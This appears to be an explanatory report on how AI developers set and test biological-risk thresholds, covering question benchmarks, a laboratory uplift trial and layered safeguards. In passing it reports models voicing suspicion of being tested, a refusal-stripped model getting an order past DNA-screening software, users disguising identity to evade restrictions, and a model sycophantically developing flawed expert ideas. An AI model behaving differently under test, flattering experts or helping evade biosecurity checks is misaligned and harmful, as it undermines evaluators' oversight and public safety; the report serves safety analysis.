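The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives a reason for treating the two fields alike. If people can use a model only through the developer's own service, the developer can withdraw it, and someone will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything worse happens. This is a good argument for hacking and poisons, but it is much weaker for a contagious pathogen, because withdrawing the model doesn't stop the disease from spreading, and the first misuse that anyone notices could be the outbreak.

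### Acting on doubt

In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy to require staff to make an affirmative case that a new model was far enough below the capability threshold for stronger protections. If they could not, the company would apply those protections even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. Previously, the company had specified tests in advance and applied the protections if a model scored high enough.

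Developers usually express this standard by saying they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. The standard shifts the burden of proof from those who suspect a danger to those who want to release the model. Anthropic first acted on it in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of the model's 2025 *System card*, the developer's report on its tests, Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out the level of help that called for them.

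OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year for the same reason.

The standard suits biology because the most direct test, asking volunteers to build a working weapon with a model's help, would be unethical. Developers have to test something easier, which leaves some doubt about the real task. If doubt counted in favour of release, a developer could release almost any model.

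Applied literally, though, the standard would require protections for every model, since no set of tests can completely rule out a dangerous ability. Someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Developers also learn less from tests as models improve, because a test that a model passes easily no longer shows how far the model is from the threshold. Anthropic had this problem with a different threshold, for models that can do AI research. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that ruling it out now took judgements "more subjective than we would like".

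Anthropic's biological findings in 2026 show the same difficulty. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes that model as having probably crossed CB-1. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It treated the model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2 ones. Anthropic called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

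In 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a biological threshold and acted as if it had. In 2026 it was unsure whether a model had crossed a higher threshold, but concluded that it had not, giving its doubt less weight than the year before. The 2026 conclusion may well have been right, since giving a team significant help falls far short of replacing one of the world's leading specialists.

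Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 on 26 May, two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 findings. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic described the new wording as a clarification. In one respect the new test is harder to meet, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its most valuable member. The Mythos 5 findings would have come closer to meeting the old definition, though whether they met it would also have depended on how destructive a weapon the team could make.

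A CB-2 finding would have had a limited effect. At that level, Anthropic commits to applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advising policymakers. It only recommends the more demanding measure, security good enough to stop most governments from stealing the model, for the whole industry. Anthropic had also already gone beyond ASL-3 by adding new biology and chemistry classifiers to Fable 5 and giving Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners.

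In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 judged that model no more capable overall than Fable 5. The policy calls for a separate published risk analysis only when a new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, so such a finding lets the company rely on its earlier analysis. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion on CB-2 as the June card.

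Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers the newest release, from November. It reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, though Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Three outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the underlying model before release. Both versions were more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes it harder to predict their behaviour in ordinary use. Testers also have a harder time ruling out a dangerous ability if a model behaves differently when tested.

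OpenAI has applied the standard to cybersecurity as well. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, so the uncertainty affected how its staff could work with the model as well as the decision about whether to release it.

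### How much doubt is too much

A simple calculation can show how much doubt justifies a delay. Suppose a developer can release a model now or hold it back for three months. Let *p* be the probability that releasing it now would lead to serious harm that the delay would prevent. C_harm is the loss from that harm, and C_delay is the loss from a delay that turns out to be unnecessary.

Releasing the model has an expected cost of *p* × C_harm. Holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_delay, because the delay is wasted only if there would have been no harm. Holding back is therefore the cheaper choice when:

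*p* > C_delay / (C_delay + C_harm)

All the costs in the next table are invented to show how the rule behaves.

| Invented case | C_delay | C_harm | Hold back if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, cheap delay | $1 billion | $9 billion | 10% |
| Pandemic, cheap delay | $1 billion | $10 trillion | 0.01% |
| Pandemic, expensive delay | $100 billion | $10 trillion | 1% |
| Smaller pandemic, expensive delay | $100 billion | $1 trillion | 9% |

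The delay costs the same in the first two rows, but the developer needs a thousand times less evidence of danger to justify it for the pandemic. Much of the gap is due to irreversibility, since C_harm is lower when the victims can recover. A developer can also reverse a needless delay by releasing the model the next day, whereas it can't undo a pandemic it helped to start.

The last two rows make the answer less clear. Changing both costs can raise the pandemic threshold from 0.01% to 9%, almost the same as for the cyberattack. If *p* were 0.1%, the rule would favour delay in the second row and release in all the others.

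People have serious reasons to disagree about the size of these losses. If the model would speed up the search for new medicines, delaying its release also leads to deaths. Assigning a dollar value to deaths is contentious, and nobody has good data on how bad an engineered pandemic would be. The result also depends on whose losses go into the formula. A developer bears most of the loss from its own missed sales but only a small part of the harm from a pandemic, so a company that counted only its own losses would release models too readily.

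The definition of *p* leads to two more disputes because it includes only harm that the delay would prevent. Waiting may prevent very little if a rival is about to release an equally capable model. It also does little good if nobody uses the time to make improvements, which in biology means better safeguards or stronger public defences. The rule therefore can't justify an indefinite series of delays in which nothing improves.

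The same reasoning can also account for test results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous biological ability, and that a test detects 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Then 20 dangerous models and 855 harmless ones pass, so a model that passes still has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous.

Most models that are dangerous would never cause a pandemic, because someone would have to misuse one successfully. If that happened with one in a hundred dangerous models, releasing a model that had passed the test would carry about a 0.023% risk of a pandemic. That is more than twice the 0.01% limit for a pandemic when delay would do little harm, so the developer should hold the model back even though it passed. If safeguards stopped nine out of ten such attacks, the risk would fall to 0.0023% and release would be reasonable.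 With the 1% limit from the third row, the developer could release the model without any safeguards. These conclusions assume that the developer knows how often its test misses a dangerous model, which is hard to establish.

### The missing numbers

Developers seldom publish figures like these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%.

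Every developer scored below 25% on setting a *risk tolerance*, the largest risk that a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues think a company should state its tolerance as a probability and a severity, choose measurable signs of danger, and say in advance how well its safeguards have to work once a model shows those signs. They found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable definitions, and phrases like "may consider" where a company described when it would pause. OpenAI quantifies severity as thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not publish the probability of such harm that it would accept.

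The blog post about OpenAI's rewrite makes a similar complaint about safeguards. Its author thinks OpenAI's suggested measures against misuse point in the right direction, but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Unless OpenAI specifies that level, outsiders can't tell whether a release followed the framework.

Stelling and colleagues' scores show whether a company had written down a commitment, but not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. They acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement. They also scored the 2025 frameworks, which predate Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic defends its vagueness by arguing that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. It would rather require a developer to make a strong argument for safety and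 let others judge it.

A published number would not settle the matter either, as the invented costs show. But it would let critics see which assumption they disagree with, and a company that later accepted more risk would have to change the number in public. Written arguments are harder to compare from one year to the next, although outsiders can still examine them. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The review didn't cover biology, but Anthropic argues for its conclusions about biology in the same kind of report.

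### Anthropic's change to its commitment to pause

A threshold binds a developer most strongly if the developer promises to stop when it can't meet the requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that language in February 2026. It still promises to maintain the ASL-3 protections, but it has turned many of its stronger requirements into recommendations for the whole industry.

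Anthropic's main reason is that the total danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean expensive protections or a halt.

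The old promise was also weaker than many people had thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown everyone that the company took the danger seriously, whereas a Risk Report in which it admits to a high risk and justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

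Anthropic's current policy still commits it to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of its competitors have strong protections. Both commitments apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Finding that a model could help make a novel pathogen would not by itself oblige the company to wait.

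Anthropic can still choose to wait, and in April it added a sentence to the policy to make that clear. In the autumn it postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and its standards for how the models behave, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. The company also tested Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for longer than usual, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, but released them in November. "Pacing is not like pausing," said Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at the company.

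## Testing whether a model helps people cause biological harm

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for biology depend on whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, but testers cannot let anybody try to make one. An attacker would have to obtain materials, design, build and test a pathogen, turn it into a weapon and release it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, says it is "really hard to test the end-to-end risk", so researchers test parts of the process instead. Some give models exam questions about laboratory work. Others watch beginners use a model to solve biology problems on a computer, and a few have put beginners in a real laboratory. So far, the results have become less alarming as the tests have become more realistic, but specialists disagree about how reassuring this is.

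### Why cyberattacks are easier to test

To test whether a model can break into a company's network, testers can build an imitation network and let the model attack it, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview. The imitation may lack some of the difficulties of a real network, such as staff who notice an intruder. But the model still has to find a flaw, write an exploit and run it, as it would in a real attack, and the testers learn immediately whether it got in.

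Nothing comparable exists for biology. SecureBio is a non-profit that writes many of the tests in this field. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that, because the harm requires physical work, testers are more likely to see a gradual increase in how much a model helps at each stage than a single clear threshold that the model crosses.

The law also limits how realistic a test can be. Making the components of a biological weapon to measure a model's uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In 2025 a team at Microsoft designed 76,000 modified DNA sequences to see whether they would get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The team never made any of the sequences to test whether they worked, because it had been warned that doing so could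 be mistaken for weapons development. Testers instead use harmless organisms, computer exercises and written questions, and then have to infer the real danger from the results.

### Question sets

The best-known set of questions is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to troubleshoot virus experiments. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they answered. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about the same as teams of top human virologists. An earlier model, OpenAI's o3, had already outscored 94% of the experts in their own specialities.

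The experts' average score of 22% understates their knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question comes with 4 to 10 statements and that the person or model has to pick out all the correct ones. If a question has five statements and errors are independent, an expert who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time will get the whole question right only 24% of the time, while a model that is right 90% of the time will score 59%. A large gap in scores can therefore come from a much smaller gap in knowledge. The experts could use any resource except AI and colleagues, but had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

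The Virology Capabilities Test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, therefore describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge and not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. It ranks its own model, Beam, among the highest performers, but only on questions without images. Of the 279 questions the report counts in the full test, 172 need images, so Beam answered the other 107, on which experts had scored 21.1%. Hindustan Times counts 322 questions in the full test. Scores reported for two models may therefore be based on different questions.

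Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected organisations in June, SecureBio tested it with the company's biological content filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives scores of about 54% on the virology test and 60% on a similar test of molecular biology. On World-Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, the model scored 68%, about nine percentage points more than OpenAI's previous flagship. It did better than every human expert SecureBio had tested on any of its four question sets. The virology score is slightly below the range reported in May, although no model SecureBio had tested did better on those questions. This is probably because SecureBio's 54% is for the model without Codex, OpenAI's software for running it on longer tasks, and such differences in set-up mean that a gap of a few points between two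 reports is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

Results like these have made question sets less useful for deciding whether to release a model. When models did worse than experts, a company could cite a low score as evidence that its model was safe. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who also worked on the main laboratory trial argues that companies can no longer do this, because models now outperform experts on most of the tests. A low score would still be reassuring if the model answered as well as it could. A high score shows that the model has knowledge an attacker might want, but not whether an attacker could extract and use it.

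SecureBio also publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on several tests into a single score. It uses the same method as the general capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research institute. SecureBio's dashboard for the index covers more than three years of models from nine companies, all tested with identical settings so that differences in set-up don't distort the comparison. Scores have risen clearly from one generation of models to the next.

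SecureBio adds that some newer models score lower than older ones from the same company because they refuse more of the questions. The index therefore partly measures how often models refuse. It also combines only tests of what a model can do on a computer, so a rising index cannot show whether a beginner in a laboratory is more likely to succeed.

### Work on a computer

Some newer tests give a model a goal and software tools, then have it plan the work, write code and produce a finished result. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) built *ABC-Bench*, a set of such tasks, because models can increasingly do computer-based biology that once required an experienced biologist. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models exceed human experts on well-documented tasks that consist mostly of coding, but are closer to expert level on tasks that require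 biological creativity.

GPT-5.6 Sol did well on this kind of work too. When asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, it recovered 82% of the originals' performance on average. In another exercise, a version with its refusals removed reliably found a way to get an order past a commercial DNA-screening program. The method was already known, and SecureBio thought it would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. Because software does the screening, this test is about as realistic as a cyber test.

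These exercises show what a model can do alone. An attacker would be a person using a model, and the person may ask poor questions or misunderstand the answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long computing task each, with or without AI, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants using AI could consult several leading models of mid-2025 and compare the models' answers.

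Novice participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, was 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets where a comparison was possible, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. Hindustan Times reports that they scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, six points above the experts.

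The blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so despite the reported fourfold gain, novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they were supposed to have AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Some questions were available online with their answers, so the researchers stopped using one set early. For one task, they gave everyone the key scientific paper, which probably understated how useful the AI would be to someone who had to find the paper first.

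The most informative result is that the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. Many participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answer. So the user can limit performance even when the task is only to answer questions, and in a laboratory the user also has to do the work by hand.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory test so far between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, a randomised controlled trial, which is the design medical researchers use to test whether a drug works. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time. This one had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on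 experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off.

The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless virus to model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three as the main outcome. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

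Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant, either overall or on any single task. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded at this about six days earlier. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the success rates for growing cells were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But leaving out the people who gave up makes the comparison less reliable, because AI may have affected who stayed.

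The trial has an unusually good design for research on this question, and its advisers included specialists in biosecurity and virology. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The forum had a seat on the advisory board and some input into the design, but no authority over it. The researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the laboratory work ended, though before they knew which participants had used AI. Even with the lower mark, very few people passed.

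### Four completions against five

With so few successes, a little luck could have changed the result. One more completion in the AI group would have made the two rates practically equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. The AI group would have needed 13 completions, against the internet group's five, for its advantage to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level on the trial's own test.

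The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the data fit reasonably well with any rate from about 1.6% to 17% for people with AI, so the models might have cut successes by about three-quarters or more than doubled them. An increase of fivefold or more is hard to reconcile with the data.

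The trial's planners had expected many more successes. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. These groups also expected many more successes than there were.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI | AI rate divided by internet rate |
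|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The trial clearly shows that the forecasters underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner. At the median forecast of a 27% success rate, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only 4 did. However, every ratio in the last column lies within the confidence interval, so the forecasters may still have been right that AI roughly doubles a beginner's chances.

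Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards how likely a trial of this size was to detect a real effect. If AI doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

Given these figures, a null result from a small trial is some evidence of safety, but less than a developer might assume. Take the hypothetical 1,000 models from the section on thresholds, 100 of them dangerous. Suppose that a model counts as dangerous if it doubles the odds, and that the test catches only 36% of such models rather than 80%. Then 64 dangerous models pass along with the 855 harmless ones, and the chance that a model that passed is dangerous rises from 2.3% to 7%.

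The researchers also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, so that data from the tasks many people completed could help estimate AI's effect on the tasks few completed. The model estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 85%. This analysis was *post hoc*, meaning that the researchers chose it after seeing that the main comparison had too few successes. Such analyses deserve less trust because there are usually several reasonable ways to analyze the data, and these may give different answers. However, several alternative models gave similar pooled estimates.

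The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. The results suggest that mid-2025 models helped beginners somewhat, mostly by helping them start tasks and make progress on them. They rule out the possibility that those models transformed what beginners could do in eight weeks. They don't show that the models gave no uplift, although people often summarize the trial that way.

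### Bad hands or bad advice

Beginners may have failed because laboratory work requires physical skill that no chatbot can supply, or because the chatbots gave them wrong answers. These explanations have very different implications, since newer models can fix only the wrong answers.

The original paper contains evidence for both. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users. On the other hand, the models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Joe Torres, a senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Some participants also made little use of what was available, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

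In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out where the DNA task had gone wrong. The first step, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, needs no manual skill. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials had chosen correctly, but only 12 went on to succeed, so most of the failures seemed to have happened at the bench.

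According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 succeeded. The success rate for the manual part could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 21% by the original count.

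That recount weakens the idea that poor manual skill explains the result, but doesn't rule it out. The 29 may have been more careful workers than the others, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than the 41% suggests. And more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is plausible, but they evaluated the newer models' advice without testing whether people could follow it in a laboratory. In May 2026, Active Site expected to publish a follow-up trial later that year.

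### The sceptics' case

Some virologists and historians of weapons programmes think that tests of knowledge miss what makes biological weapons hard to make. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly virus takes much more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Experiments often fail, and a scientist has to work out why. Researchers use the term *tacit knowledge* for know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down.

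Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, makes the related point that people who need a model's help are the least able to tell when its advice is bad. Active Site's trial gives her some support, as do Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview and its Opus models with PhD-level biologists. The biologists worked faster and wrote better experimental plans with the models than with the internet alone, but every plan still contained errors serious enough to make it fail. Anthropic's evaluators also found that when an expert proposed an idea that could not work, the model often developed it enthusiastically instead of pointing out the problem.

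Another argument is that models might improve more slowly in biology than they have in coding if progress depends on slow laboratory measurements. Language models learned to write from an enormous supply of text, but a *biological design tool*, a specialised model that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological systems, has to learn from biological data. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) calls data "a critical bottleneck" and notes that most large-scale collection still serves ordinary research rather than model training. This argument is a better reason to doubt that AI will soon design entirely new pathogens than to doubt that it can guide somebody through making a known one, because scientists have already published much of the knowledge that would require.

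Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply on behalf of SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that sceptics use “tacit knowledge” to describe skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but say the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. Many people already have these skills. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

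Active Site's results give some support to both sides. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it unaided. That fits SecureBio's view of basic skills. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, even with free materials, a working laboratory and no need for secrecy. Luca Righetti, another senior author, argues that the success of even a few novices should not be dismissed. An attacker could also work for longer than the eight weeks participants had. The two sides disagree about whether a dangerous project can avoid the problems that take years of experience to solve, which none of these tests was designed to measure.

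Many of the sceptics' points apply to beginners and offer no reassurance about experts. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says AI amplifies trained researchers' expertise rather than replacing it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a Guardian report. Someone with laboratory skills can recognise a bad answer and use a good one. SecureBio's own scientists judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with work that could be used for good or harm, although it still needed human judgement. These findings are relevant to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold and OpenAI's Critical level, which concern novel threats. A developer can learn little about either from a trial with undergraduates.

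### From uplift to danger

Even a perfect measure of uplift in the laboratory would not give the probability of an attack. Active Site's participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps, some of them simplified, as separate exercises rather than as a single project. The trial did not test whether anyone could produce a pathogen in quantity or release it, and it did not measure how many people want to do so.

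Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to use their judgement to bridge this gap. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that in 2028 humans would cause an outbreak, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, after the forecasters had learned the results, the median was 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

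The survey also asked about hypothetical future trials. If 25% of people with AI succeeded and the rate without AI was still 5%, the median forecast of an outbreak rose to 0.7%. Forecasters therefore associated a fivefold increase in beginners' laboratory success with roughly double the risk, which makes sense if skill is one barrier among several. These forecasts are opinions about a rare event, and the same group had just overestimated the trial's main result by a factor of five, but they give a rough idea of how a change in a test result might translate into danger.

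The forecasters predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that models have recently improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected, so these predictions could be too low.

### Testing at the speed of release

Critics commonly object that all this evidence describes old models. By METR's count, companies launched four new frontier models during the trial, and the results did not appear until six months after the laboratory work ended. Developers usually have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to the planned release, which is too short for an eight-week trial. For one assessment in April 2026, SecureBio had access to a pre-release model for eight days. In that time it established that the model beat all the experts on the question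 sets, but the results of the longer computer tasks were less conclusive.

The METR post proposes running laboratory trials on a separate timetable, about twice a year, and using each one to check what scores on the quick tests mean. If a model with a certain score gave people little uplift in the last trial, evaluators would have some basis for expecting little uplift from a new model with the same score. However, the relationship between scores and uplift may change as people learn to use the models better or developers build tools around them. A trial can therefore underestimate what a model will let people do a few months later.

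The main obstacles to these trials are staff time and experience, not money. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. But it took four people more than a year of full attention, and few teams have the experience to repeat it. Trials with experts will be harder still, because there are fewer experts to recruit and success is hard to define when the task is to create something new. Work that advances dangerous research also needs closer oversight.

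The proposal depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds more uplift than the quick tests suggested, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can strengthen the safeguards, though it will have accepted a higher risk for a few months. The METR post acknowledges that this is not good enough when a release cannot be reversed or when the possible harm in those months is too great. It also advises companies to build and test their safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the filters that screen biological questions probably took months to develop.

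## Judging the safeguards built into a model

A developer that builds its safeguards early, as the METR post advises, still has to find out whether they work. It can repair a faulty safeguard quickly, but cannot take back the answers the safeguard has already let through. Someone judging a release needs to know how hard the safeguards are to defeat, how consistently they hold, how much legitimate work they block, and how soon the developer notices and repairs a failure.

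### How the layers work

One layer of safeguards is trained into the model itself. After training a model on a large body of text, the developer trains it further on dangerous requests paired with refusals, until it refuses similar requests by itself. This usually doesn't remove the underlying knowledge, so the model can still give a full answer to a dangerous request that it fails to recognise.

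Classifiers run separately from the model, so they don't depend on its judgement. They can screen requests, to stop misuse before the model writes anything, and answers, to catch dangerous text produced by an innocent-looking question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds its classifiers for biology. Staff write rules for telling permitted content from restricted content, prepare training examples that follow the rules, and train a small AI model on them. They then check that the classifier still catches dangerous requests and lets more harmless ones through. When the classifier flags a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 5, which has weaker biological abilities than Fable 5, so a student whose harmless question is flagged by mistake can still get an answer.

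Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are very likely harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the filter then reaches only harmless material.

Account monitoring covers more than a single exchange, which matters because fifty questions about growing a virus may add up to a worrying project even if each is unremarkable alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all monitor how accounts behave, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of research that could support biological weapons, in which users had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Anthropic suspected that the people in each case had ties to a government or military in a country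 it had banned, had deliberately hidden their location and identity, or both, according to an NBC News report that Common Dreams quotes. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company responded by banning accounts and strengthening its safeguards.

Monitoring rarely reveals what somebody intends. A virologist with a grant and a laboratory can give a good explanation for asking almost any question about viruses. Over 30 days Anthropic identified about 35 research efforts of possible concern, but it could not say whether the people behind them meant harm, and those in the five cases were working scientists. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn that safeguards in the model are less effective against insiders, who can get around identity checks and monitoring.

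Developers also run *bug bounties*, which reward outsiders for reporting gaps, and Anthropic's ASL-3 package includes one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a further programme, in which researchers can submit ways around the model's cybersecurity safeguards through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

These layers work together only on a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals and run it without filters or monitoring.

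### What a repair cannot undo

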